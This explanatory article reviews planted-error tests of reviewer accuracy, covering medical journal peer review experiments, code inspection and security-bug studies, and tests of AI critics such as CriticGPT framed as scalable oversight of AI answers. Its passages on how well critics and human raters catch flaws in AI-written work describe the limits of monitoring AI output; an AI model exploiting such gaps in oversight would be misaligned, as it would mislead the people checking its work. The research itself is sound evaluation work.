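# How reliably reviewers detect planted errors, and whether AI critics can close the gap

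## What does a planted-error test measure?

Journals, software teams and audit firms depend on reviewers to read finished work and report what is wrong with it. A planted-error test measures how well reviewers do this. A researcher puts known mistakes into a manuscript, a program or a set of audit papers, gives it to reviewers and counts how many of the mistakes they report. Schroter, Black and colleagues ran such a test on about 600 reviewers at the BMJ, a general medical journal (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004). Researchers now also give these tests to *AI critics*, models that read a piece of work and list the problems they find.

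Why plant errors at all, when real work has plenty? The trouble with *natural errors*, the ones an author makes without being asked to, is that nobody has a complete list of them. If a reviewer finds four flaws in a real paper, we don't know whether that is four out of four or four out of forty. A *planted error* is one the tester put there, so the tester knows the total. (Whether planted errors resemble natural ones is a separate question.)

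This measurement matters to people who work on AI safety because developers train many AI models partly on human ratings of the models' answers, and those ratings are only as good as the raters' ability to spot errors. As the answers get longer and harder, people can no longer check them fully. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help people judge AI work correctly past that point. One proposed method is to use an AI critic, a model that reads the answer first and points out its flaws to the human. But a person who can't check the work unaided also can't tell what the critic missed or whether it made a problem up. With planted errors, the tester at least knows what was there to find. This is one reason McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid programmers to plant bugs in model-written code when they built CriticGPT, an early AI critic at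 OpenAI.

### Running the test

The tester first chooses a piece of work, preferably one whose original the reviewers cannot look up. Schroter and colleagues took three published papers, removed the authors' names, and changed the titles and the stated study locations. Some reviewers still found the originals through literature searches. For AI critics, the original may have been in the model's training data. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by using 30 preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from April and July 2026, after the knowledge cut-off of every model in the study.

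The tester then alters the paper. Some alterations make it contradict itself. In the abstract of one astrophysics preprint, Zubeldia and colleagues had a model change 14 dwarf galaxies to 140, while the body of the paper still listed 14. In another, the model changed a method's running time from 4 minutes to 6, which no longer fits the stated speed-up of about 200 times over a 13-hour computation. A careful reader can catch both errors from the paper alone. Other planted errors are *omissions*, in which needed information is missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, deleted the sentence in one psychology paper that explained how its main measure was calculated. An omission leaves no false statement to find, so the reviewer has to know what should be there.

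The tester records every change in an answer key, and mistakes in the key make the score less accurate. Litvak spot-checked the 100 planted errors in that study but did not verify all of them by hand. If a few are not really errors, a reviewer who rightly passes over them loses points. Zubeldia and colleagues used a program that accepted an edit only if the passage to be replaced occurred exactly once, the edit changed it, no citation marker changed, and the paper still compiled. These checks catch botched edits but not edits that leave the text true. One of their "subtle" citation errors drops the word "Schechter-like" from a sentence about a mathematical model borrowed from an earlier paper. The shorter sentence is vaguer but still correct, so a reviewer can reasonably let it pass.

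The reviewers then get the altered copy without the key. They may or may not know that they are taking part in a test. The BMJ reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study.

Finally, someone matches the reviewers' comments to the key. For the BMJ papers, two researchers did this independently, without knowing who had written which review, and their counts agreed closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was only 0.65 when pairs of editors in the same study graded the overall quality of the reviews. In tests of AI critics, models often do the matching. Zubeldia and colleagues used a majority vote of three models from different companies. One author then repeated 132 of the decisions, all on a single paper, without seeing the votes, and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a catch that the author rejected,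 so the share of errors counted as caught was slightly higher by the panel's count (34.8%) than by the author's (31.1%).

### Three matches out of twelve comments

Two numbers come out of all this, or ought to. The *detection rate*, which statisticians call recall, is the share of the known errors that the reviewer reports:

detection rate = known errors reported ÷ all known errors

*Precision* is the share of the reviewer's reported problems that are real:

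precision = real problems reported ÷ all problems reported

A *false alarm* is a reported problem that is not real. A false alarm that an AI critic invents is usually called a *hallucinated problem*. A *nitpick* is a real problem that is too minor to be worth the reader's time.

Suppose a paper has nine planted errors, and a reviewer lists twelve problems, three of which match the answer key. The detection rate is 3 ÷ 9, or 33%. With only the answer key, the tester can't tell whether the other nine comments are false alarms or point to real flaws in the original paper. Precision could therefore be anywhere from 25% (3 ÷ 12), if all nine are false alarms, to 100%, if all nine point to real flaws.

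Few papers seem to be free of errors before a tester plants any. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 over 2,500 published AI papers. It flagged an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper, such as wrong formulas or miscalculated table entries, and at least one mistake in 99% of the papers. The researchers checked 316 of the flags by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. These flags came from papers in which the checker had already flagged something potentially serious, so the 83% may not hold for papers in general. Still, a tester who plants nine errors in a published paper should expect it to contain more than nine.

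A real test leaves far more comments unjudged than the toy example does. In June 2026 Litvak ran GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, on ten altered psychology papers with ten planted errors each. It caught 71 of the 100 errors and made 512 comments in total. Nobody has judged the other 440 or so comments, so Litvak reports no precision. Detection rate alone also favors reviewers who comment more, since a reviewer who complains about everything will catch some of the planted errors.

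One remedy is to have experts check every comment. If they find that the nine unmatched comments in the example include five real flaws (two of them nitpicks) and four false alarms, precision is 8 ÷ 12, or 67%. If nitpicks don't count as useful, it drops to 6 ÷ 12, or 50%. Both figures are defensible, so it helps to record nitpicks and false alarms separately, as McAleese and colleagues did.

Expert checking also needs a rule for what counts as one comment. Without one, a reviewer who packs three complaints into a paragraph would get a different precision from one who numbers them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for which 45 scientists rated reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, defines an item as a single criticism of one specific aspect of the paper. The researchers split the human reviews into items by hand, using bullet points, numbering and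 paragraph breaks as guides, and gave each item to scientists from the matching subfield. This work is slow and expensive, which helps explain why many testers skip it.

The other remedy is a *clean copy*, a version of the same work with no planted errors. Anything a reviewer reports in it is either a natural error or a false alarm. A clean copy also exposes lucky hits. A reviewer who complains about sample size in every paper will "catch" a planted error in the sample size, but will make the same complaint about the clean copy.

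Testing a clean copy doesn't show which comments identify natural errors and which are false alarms. Somebody still has to judge each comment, which is much harder than matching comments to a key. Zubeldia and colleagues used panels of three models for both jobs. When the panel matched comments to the key, the votes of any two judges correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. When a similar panel decided whether general complaints about clean copies were justified, the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58, and the human check did not cover those decisions. The detection rate is therefore more reliable than the false-alarm rate, which should have wider error bars than it usually gets, particularly where models did the judging.

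### Why rates from different studies don't line up

A detection rate depends at least as much on the errors as on the reviewer. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors of four types at three levels of severity, and the table shows the share that AI reviewers caught in 15 machine learning preprints from July 2026. The figures are averages over nine reviewers, built mainly on GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

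| Type of planted error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (the cited paper does not support the claim) | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Numbers | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Mathematics | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
| General issues | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

These reviewers would have caught about a fifth of the errors if a tester had planted only subtle citation errors, and four fifths if the tester had planted only blatant general issues. More severe errors are not always easier to find. The reviewers spotted subtle general issues, such as typos and repeated words, more often than "clear" ones, such as a method that contradicts the results.

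Testers also tune the difficulty, sometimes openly. Litvak's first set of errors was too easy for the models to be a useful test, so Litvak made the errors harder, largely by deleting text instead of inserting mistakes. McAleese and colleagues asked their programmers to check that an AI critic missed each planted bug in at least one of three attempts. Tuning makes sense because a test that everyone passes is useless, but the score then depends on how hard the tester made the errors.

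Tests also differ in the number of errors per document. Zubeldia and colleagues planted four in each copy, Bianchi and colleagues six, Litvak ten, and Schroter and colleagues fourteen, nine of them major. Schroter and colleagues point out that a human reviewer who has already found enough to reject a paper may stop looking. Many errors can also make reviewers search harder, as some of the BMJ reviewers did when they realised that somebody had corrupted the papers deliberately. For AI reviewers the effect is unclear. Zubeldia and colleagues found no sign that a blatant error draws attention away from the others, but they could not test whether the number of errors matters because every altered copy had four. Planting few errors also makes the scores coarser. With nine errors in a paper, one extra catch raises the detection rate by 11 percentage points.

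The detection rate also depends on whose findings are counted. Some rates describe an average reviewer, and others the best of several. Still others use *pooling*, which combines the findings of reviewers who worked separately and counts an error as caught if any of them reported it. Litvak's best single system caught 71 errors, and all the systems pooled caught 93.

Two studies may report similar detection rates by coincidence. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, and their best system caught 71.6% of them, almost exactly the same as Litvak's 71 in 100. Both results come from GPT-5.5, and Litvak calls them very similar, but the tests were different. Litvak used psychology papers, deleted text as well as altering it, and set the model's reasoning effort to high. Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in formulas,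 claims, reasoning and experimental design. They ran the model without extra reasoning, inside a program that feeds it the paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary. Without that program, GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors in Nguyen and colleagues' papers, and without extra reasoning it caught 66% of those in Litvak's. We can't infer from this gap which set of errors was harder, because the instructions and scoring also differed. The comparison within Nguyen and colleagues' study is more reliable because it uses the same altered papers, and it shows that the reading program raised GPT-5.5's detection rate from 59.8% to 71.6%.

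## How many planted errors do journal reviewers find?

In three large experiments at medical journals, the average reviewer reported between a quarter and a third of the main errors the researchers had planted. The rate was similar across the experiments even though the papers, errors and reviewers differed.

Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, made up a paper about a trial in which propranolol, a heart drug, appeared to relieve migraine. They planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, sent it to all 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and got 203 reviews back. On average, reviewers reported about 34% of the major errors and 23% of the minor ones. The paper's results did not support its conclusions, and 68% of the reviewers did not realize this.

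Reviewers vary widely around these averages. In *Reliability of Editors' Subjective Quality Ratings of Peer Reviews of Manuscripts*, Callaham, Baxt and colleagues (1998) compared the number of flaws that 124 reviewers reported in a fictitious manuscript with the ratings editors had given their ordinary reviews. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. The correlation between rating and flaws reported was 0.53, so the ratings account for a little over a quarter of the variation. This is some evidence that counting planted errors measures something editors care about. How often reviewers recommended acceptance poorly predicted how many flaws they could find.

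### Two errors out of eight

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that the BMJ had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. They wanted to know whether people review better when they don't know who wrote the paper, or when they have to sign their review. Two groups got the paper with the authors' names and two got it without them, and one group in each pair had to sign. A fifth group received the paper in the journal's usual way and did not know it was part of a study.

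In 221 reports, reviewers commented on an average of two of the eight planted weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports helped. Reviewers who didn't know who the authors were found an average of 1.7 weaknesses if they signed and 2.1 if they didn't. Those who knew found 1.8 if they signed and 1.9 if they didn't. The 1.9 average combines reviewers who knew they were being tested with reviewers who didn't, so it can't show whether knowing affected how many weaknesses they found.

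Richard Smith, then the BMJ's editor, reported in an editorial, *Peer review* (1997), that nobody found more than five of the eight errors and 16% of the reviewers found none. He remarked that one might conclude from the experiment that peer review "does not work".

Reviewers who didn't know who the authors were had only about half the odds of recommending rejection, even though they found about as many errors as the other reviewers. The estimate is imprecise (the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.3 to 1.0), but it suggests that a recommendation depends on more than the number of errors a reviewer notices.

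### The BMJ training trial

The largest of the three experiments, also at the BMJ, tested whether training would help reviewers. Schroter and colleagues published the main results in 2004. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) uses the same data to report which errors the reviewers caught.

Researchers randomly assigned 607 reviewers to a full-day workshop, a mailed self-taught package, or no training. Everyone reviewed one paper before the training. Those who returned a review received a second paper two to three months after the training, and those who completed the second received a third about six months later. Each paper described a randomized controlled trial, an experiment that assigns participants to treatments by chance, and had nine major and five minor errors in its methods or reporting. The trials dealt with medical records and communication,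 which concern every branch of medicine, so that reviewers would not need specialist knowledge.

On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. On the second they found 2.71 (30%), and on the third 3.0 (33%). They did worse on the minor errors. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on the quality of established journals, gives averages of 0.85 to 1.09 out of five, or about a fifth. Houghton also reports a standard deviation of 1.8 to 1.9 for the major errors, so it was not unusual for a reviewer to find only one of them, or as many as four.

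Part of the rise from 2.58 to 3.0 came from weaker reviewers dropping out rather than from reviewers improving with practice. People who completed only the first review found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, while those who went on to do at least one more found 2.67. Those who stayed averaged 2.71 on the second paper, so they barely improved, even though many of them had received training in between.

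In all three papers, the error reviewers caught most often was biased randomization, meaning that participants were not truly assigned to groups by chance. This is among the most serious errors a trial can have, because the groups may have differed before treatment. Even so, fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejecting the paper reported it, compared with somewhat over 60% of those who recommended rejection.

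Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context, probably because catching them takes knowledge from outside the paper, whereas a reviewer can judge the randomization from a few sentences in the methods section.

#### What the training changed

Of the 141 workshop participants who answered, 114 expected the training to improve their reviews. The table shows how the three groups performed afterwards.

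| Group | Major errors found, second paper | Major errors found, third paper | Recommended rejecting the second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found about one more of the nine major errors than untrained reviewers did, and the mailed package helped at least as much as the full-day workshop. On the third paper, the advantage shrank to 0.66 errors for the package and 0.47 for the workshop. These differences were no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for reviewers' performance on the first paper and for the number of comparisons. They concluded that short training has only a slight impact and did not recommend it.

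The table shows that trained reviewers found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, and that the gap narrowed because untrained reviewers improved by more. This doesn't quite fit the description people often give, of a training effect that wore off within months. Perhaps reviewing two badly flawed papers had taught the untrained group some of what the others learned from the training. The errors in the third paper may also have been easier to find. The trial can't separate these explanations because everyone reviewed the papers in the same order.

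The advantage may well have lasted. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, looked for every randomized trial of reviewer training up to April 2022. According to Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, only the BMJ trial had measured error detection. Cochrane reports that reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors with training and 2.7 without, which closely matches the results for the third paper. The difference of 0.55 has a confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.90, which excludes zero, though Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as low. Even with that gain, trained reviewers would have missed nearly two thirds of the major errors.

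A much smaller exercise gave a similar result. For *Quality of the reviews submitted by attendees of a workshop*, researchers planted eight errors in the report of a randomized trial and e-mailed it to the 25 participants of a workshop on peer review. The 16 who sent back reviews found a median of three errors, with a range of zero to six. Fourteen noticed that the paper drew a wrong conclusion, but only half noticed the problem with the randomization and only five the problem with masking (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment). The researchers concluded that reviewers "readily identified" the major errors, which seems generous given that half missed the randomization problem.

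The same reviews scored 4.12 on a five-point quality scale, while BMJ reviewers had averaged 2.71 on a version of that scale. The scale covers qualities such as whether the comments are constructive and well supported, and a review can score well on those while missing most of the paper's errors. With 16 volunteers and no control group, this exercise provides little evidence about the effect of workshops.

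### Did they stop when they had enough?

These scores count only the errors reviewers wrote down, and reviewers may have noticed more. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers sent the BMJ paper with eight errors. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled telling the journal that the paper had several fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. She listed three and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one.

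Greenhalgh did not know that the paper was part of an experiment, which would put her in Godlee's fifth group. She was sure that many others had also chosen to "fire a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" and get back to work. She thought that peer review was a scholarly job of interpretation and judgement, but that the BMJ's staff treated it as a technical job of spotting errors.

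This is a good objection, and Schroter and colleagues concede that it may apply to their trial too. A reviewer who already has three sound reasons to reject a paper gains nothing by writing down a fourth. But how much of the shortfall can this objection explain?

It doesn't explain the lowest scores. If Greenhalgh's three flaws were all among the eight planted ones, she did better than the average reviewer, who reported two. Somebody who stops after finding enough to sink a paper has found something, yet 16% of the reviewers reported none of the planted errors. (A few of them may have rejected the paper for some flaw that was not on the list.)

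Reviewers' recommendations suggest that stopping early is not the main reason for low scores. If it were, reviewers who want a paper revised should report more errors than those who reject it, since they have good reason to list every problem they see for the authors to fix. In the experiment with the made-up migraine trial, they reported fewer. The 117 reviewers who recommended rejection named 39% of the major errors, the 67 who recommended revision named 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance named 17%. Schroter and colleagues also found that BMJ reviewers who did not reject the papers had found fewer errors.

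One weakness of this comparison is that reviewers who find more errors are more likely to reject, so the rejecting group probably contains the sharpest readers, who may have noticed many more errors than they reported. The recommendations don't show how many more. But even if we generously assume that everyone who rejected the migraine paper spotted twice as many major errors as they reported, the average for all reviewers would rise from 34% to about 57%, leaving more than four in ten undetected.

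The objection also doesn't apply to reviewers who didn't recommend rejection, because they hadn't found enough to condemn the paper and so can't have stopped for that reason. They made up about 40% of those who gave a recommendation on the migraine paper. On the first BMJ paper, 30% of the people who stayed in the trial and 42% of those who left after one review did not recommend rejection. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the most appropriate verdict on papers this poor.

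So the published rates probably understate what the better reviewers notice, perhaps by a lot, and are about right for the rest. How much this matters depends on what the review is for. A review that lists only three fatal flaws is enough for an editor who just has to decide whether to publish, but not for an author who wants to fix the paper or anyone who relies on the review to show that a particular part of the work is sound.

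### When reviewers have to answer every question

One way to keep reviewers from stopping early is to give them a form that requires an answer on every point. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) tested such a form, an online tool called COBPeer, in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*. They used 119 real manuscripts reporting randomized trials, as first submitted, so the gaps were natural errors rather than planted ones.

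The tool covers nine areas. Eight come from CONSORT, a standard list of what a trial report should contain, such as how the researchers assigned patients to groups and what harms they observed. The ninth is whether the paper's main outcome is the one the researchers registered in advance. For each area, the tool specifies what information the paper should give, and the reviewer has to say whether it is there.

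Chauvin and colleagues recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a trial. Each completed an online training module and then assessed one manuscript, with instructions to take no more than 30 minutes. Chauvin's team compared these assessments with the journals' own first-round reviews of the same manuscripts, crediting the journal if any of its reviewers had raised a problem. Pairs of experts in systematic reviews (studies that combine the results of many trials) decided the correct answers.

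The beginners with the tool detected 86% of the incompletely reported CONSORT areas, compared with 20% for the journals' reviewers. For changes to the main outcome, which a reviewer can find only by looking up the trial's registration, the beginners detected 61% and the journals' reviewers 11%.

The beginners also raised more false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues measured *specificity*, the share of adequately reported CONSORT areas that a reviewer correctly leaves alone, at 61% for the beginners and 77% for the usual reviewers.

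Working back from the published rates, roughly three and a half of the nine areas in a typical manuscript were inadequate. A beginner with the tool flagged about five areas, three of them correctly. The journal's reviewers together flagged fewer than two, and fewer than one correctly. On these rough figures, the beginners had higher precision, at about 59% against 38%, despite their lower specificity. They raised more false alarms because they flagged many more areas.

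The usual reviewers raised concerns about 20% of the incomplete CONSORT areas and 23% of the complete ones, so an editor could not have told from their comments which areas had gaps.

The comparison is hard on the reviewers because nobody had asked them to check these nine areas, and the researchers counted silence as approval. The reviewers may have spent their time on whether the trial made sense, which the tool doesn't cover. The experts who wrote the answer key also marked an area as incomplete only if the missing information would be a real barrier to a systematic review, so some of the "false alarms" on both sides were probably minor omissions.

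Despite these reservations, the study is relevant to Greenhalgh's objection. People with no experience of reviewing trials can find most of the gaps in a paper when they have a short list of things to look for and must give an answer for each. Low detection rates in ordinary reviews are therefore partly due to how journals ask for reviews. The study doesn't show whether such a tool would help reviewers find more planted errors like those at the BMJ, many of which can't be found just by checking that information is present.

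### Old papers from one field

Most of this evidence is old, and nearly all of it is medical. The experiments with the migraine paper and the eight-error paper date from 1998, and the BMJ training trial from 2004. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) collected 22 randomized trials of ways to improve reviewing at biomedical journals, only seven of them published since 2004. Researchers kept using planted errors after 2004. Emerson and colleagues used them in 2010 to test whether reviewers go easier on positive results, and *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, a pilot trial from 2017, put ten errors into each of five neurology papers to teach residents peer review.

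Large experiments of this kind are difficult to arrange. *The present and future of peer review* (2025) lists some of the obstacles to randomized trials: journals and reviewers have to agree to take part, those who agree may not be typical, and people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently. The BMJ trial had all three problems. Fewer than half of the 1,256 reviewers Schroter and colleagues assessed were eligible and agreed to join. Those who joined all knew which papers were the test papers, and none were paid.

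The type of paper may affect detection rates as much as the date does. Medical reviewers have a well-known list of possible flaws in randomized trials, with biased randomization near the top. Reviewers of psychology experiments or machine learning papers work from different and often looser lists, so their detection rates could differ.

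## How many planted bugs do programmers find in code review?

Programmers tend to do better on these tests than journal reviewers. In the most detailed of the early experiments, people who read small programs found a little over half of the known bugs. They had the help of a specification describing what each program should do, and journal reviewers rarely have anything like that. In a more recent test on a short piece of code, 65% of reviewers found one planted security bug, but only 21% of a second group found a different one.

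### Two kinds of code review

The early experiments date from the era of *formal inspection*, a method Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s. Several people study the code separately, then meet to review it together. Each has a set role, such as running the meeting or explaining the code to the group. The programmers must fix every known error before the code counts as finished. The process is slow, and researchers estimated that it lengthened the development cycle for one release of 5ESS, AT&T's telephone-switching software, from 60 weeks to 70.

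Most teams now use *modern code review*, which is much lighter. A programmer proposes a change, and one or more colleagues read it on screen and write comments next to the lines. Besides finding bugs, reviews spread knowledge of the code through the team, and most of the resulting changes improve the code's structure or documentation, according to research cited in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026). A low detection rate in modern code review may therefore partly reflect what reviewers think their job is.

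### Early experiments with small programs

Myers (1978), in *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, gave 59 experienced professionals a program that arranges text into lines. It had only 63 statements and contained 15 known faults. According to Lott and Rombach (1996), in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*, 32 of the professionals looked for faults by running the program, half with access to its source code and half without. The other 27 inspected the code by hand in nine teams of three. Team members prepared alone and then met for up to 90 minutes.

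On average, the programmers in Myers's experiment found about a third of the faults. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many they found, but the inspection teams took the most time. The people who ran the program mostly tried ordinary inputs and neglected unusual ones, and they missed many failures that were obvious in the output. Of the seven methods Myers compared, the best results came from pairs who tested the program separately and then pooled their findings.

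Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, ran a larger and better-controlled experiment with 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals who wrote satellite support software for NASA. The four programs, the longest of them 365 lines, contained 34 faults in total. Some were planted, but many were natural errors.

Each participant worked on three programs and used a different method for each:

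- In *functional testing*, they ran the program on inputs chosen from the specification, without seeing the code.
- In *structural testing*, they chose inputs that would make every statement in the code run at least once, and only afterwards compared the results with the specification.
- In *code reading*, they did not run the program at all. They worked out what each small block of code did, combined these into a description of the whole program, and compared that with the specification.

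The participants found half of the faults on average and spent a little over three hours on each program. Code readers found 54%, functional testers about the same, and structural testers 41%. Among the professionals, code readers found the most faults, with 5.1 per program compared with 4.5 for functional testers and 3.3 for structural testers. This surprised the professionals, who mainly used functional testing in their jobs and thought it was the most effective method. The code readers also worked without the comments that programmers normally write to explain what each part of the code does.

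An earlier experiment, by Hetzel in 1976, found the opposite. It tested 39 students and professionals on three programs, and those who read the code did worse than those who ran it. Basili and Selby point out that Hetzel's participants used a different reading method, but Lott and Rombach's description suggests the two methods were very similar. Hetzel's readers also built up a description of the program from its smallest parts and checked it against the specification. So we can't safely conclude that reading code generally works better than running it.

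Testers often miss errors that show up when they run a program. In Basili and Selby's experiment, the testers' inputs exposed 68% of the faults on average, but the testers reported only about 70% of the faults visible in their output. Hetzel's participants noticed only about half of the failures their tests produced.

After each session, Basili and Selby asked the professionals what share of the faults they thought they had found. The average guess was 75%, but the true figure was 50%. Code readers judged their own performance best, with a correlation of 0.79 between their guesses and their results. Functional testers' guesses did not correlate with their results.

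### About half, or 20% to 40%?

Two summaries by Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheet errors, give different detection rates for code inspection. Panko (1996), in *Hitting the Wall*, reports that people catch about half of the errors. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, gives 20% to 40% for inspectors working alone. Both summaries cite work by Myers and by Selby, and the later one adds several studies from the 1990s, so the lower range does not mean that programmers got worse between 1996 and 2016.

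The original experiments don't fit the lower range very well. Basili and Selby's code readers worked alone and found 54%, which is above the range. Myers's average of one third is within it, but more than half of Myers's participants ran the program, and everyone who inspected the code did so in a team, so the average isn't a rate for single inspectors.

Four of the seven works that Panko cites for the lower range have Adam Porter as first author, and at least one of them is not about code. For that experiment, published in 1995, Porter, Votta and Basili had graduate students inspect requirements specifications, documents that set out what a program must do before anybody writes it. A missing requirement and a wrong line of code are very different things to look for. (The experiment is better known for what it showed about inspection meetings. Inspectors had already found nearly all the defects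 on their own, and only around 5% came to light in the meeting. Others have put the share as high as 25%.)

The detection rate also depends on which faults are counted. Basili and Selby reused Myers's text program, translated into other programming languages, but left out some of the more controversial faults, which reduced the number from 15 to nine. Their professionals found an average of 4.2 of the nine, or 47%, while Myers's participants found a third of the 15, or five. The two groups therefore found about the same number of faults, and the detection rate rose from 33% to 47% mostly because the second list was shorter. This comparison is rough, since the participants and methods also differed.

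54% is the better figure for one person reading a small program who has a specification and a few hours to spend. Other studies on Panko's list may well have found rates between 20% and 40%, but not every study on the list supports that range.

### Security bugs

A program with a security hole usually works perfectly well until somebody attacks it, so a reviewer who only checks that the code does its job can easily miss the hole. Reviewers don't seem to discuss security much either. In Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, only about 1% of review comments concern possible security flaws, according to research cited by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*

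Braz and colleagues also cite a 2013 experiment by Edmundson and colleagues, who hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three types. In *SQL injection*, an attacker types text that the program runs as part of a database command. In *cross-site scripting*, an attacker gets a script to run in another user's browser. In *cross-site request forgery*, a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend.

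None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities, and the more experienced ones were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist. The top scorers may therefore have done better partly because they were more willing to report possible problems.

#### The same mistake in two forms

Braz and colleagues studied why developers overlook a mistake that is easy to fix: failing to check user input. They wrote a change of about 140 lines to a Java program that manages employees' vacations, and planted one of two vulnerabilities in it. One version allowed SQL injection, a standard textbook example. The other accepted a quantity without checking its limits, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, to check that participants were taking the task seriously.

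The 146 participants reviewed the code online and knew only that the researchers were studying ways to improve code review. Most were professional developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers assigned the versions at random. After the first review, they told the participants that the code had a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited anyone who had not found it to look again.

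| | SQL injection (80 reviewers) | Unchecked quantity (66 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Reviewers were about three times as likely to find the SQL injection as the unchecked quantity. Braz and colleagues describe it as seven times more likely to be found, but their figure is a ratio of odds, not of detection rates. Threefold is still a big difference for two bugs with the same underlying cause and much the same fix. Many reviewers who found the SQL injection said it was a common vulnerability and easy to notice. The unchecked quantity has no such familiar pattern, so reviewers had to work out for themselves how someone might abuse it.

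After the warning, 20 of the 80 people who had missed the vulnerability the first time found it. Some of them explained that they had been checking whether the code was correct and hadn't thought about security. Everyone who got the warning also got a second look, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two. But nobody found the ordinary bug on the second look, which suggests that extra time alone would not have helped much. Braz and colleagues studied the effect of security instructions separately in 2022.

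Lack of attention to security can't fully explain why reviewers missed the unchecked quantity. Two thirds of them failed to find it even when they knew there was a vulnerability somewhere in 145 lines of code. Eight of them said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

Only 76 of the 146 reviewers (52%) found the ordinary bug, close to the average detection rate in Basili and Selby's experiment more than 35 years earlier.

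### When the code carries an AI label

Reviewers now read a lot of code written by AI models. To find out whether they read it differently, Khojah and colleagues asked 32 practitioners from 20 organizations to review four Python files, each with planted faults, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The files averaged 77 lines, and participants had up to ten minutes for each.

In some files, a label marked one or two passages as the output of a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI. People had written all of the original code, and the researchers made sure of that by using versions released before October 2021. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so any difference in how they read it came from the label.

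The label made people look longer. They spent about five seconds more than the usual 15 on one six-line passage, and 15 seconds more, an increase of 60%, on a more complex passage of 25 lines. For very short passages the difference was negligible.

The researchers also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between points, because short jumps usually mean close reading and long ones mean skimming. The label made no difference to jump length, and Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly. Jump length alone may not show this, because somebody who spends 60% longer on the same lines, with jumps of the same length, may be reading them twice, which many people would call thorough.

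Khojah and colleagues did not count the faults that participants found, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped anyone find more. They also told participants beforehand that nobody would assess their performance. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, but those people may have looked longer because they had already noticed a bug.

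In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 reviewers said that they had applied the same standards to all the code. The other 12 had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. A label might therefore raise the detection rate for some kinds of bug and lower it for others, depending on the reviewer.

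### Which bugs, and which reviewers?

Basili and Selby sorted their 34 faults into six types. The table shows the average share of each type that participants found by reading the code and by functional testing.

| Type of fault | Example from the programs | Code reading | Functional testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | The labels of the x and y axes are swapped | 71% | 64% |
| Initialization | The line length is set to 31 instead of 30 | 65% | 75% |
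| Interface | A routine reports that a list with one item is empty | 47% | 31% |
| Control | A new record overwrites an old one when the program should reject it | 43% | 67% |
| Data | Nothing checks whether the dictionary is full | 21% | 28% |
| Cosmetic | An error message has "to long" for "too long" | 17% | 8% |

There was only one cosmetic fault, which some people may have noticed but thought too trivial to report. Readers found more interface faults, which involve how parts of a program fit together, while functional testers found more control faults, where the program takes the wrong path.

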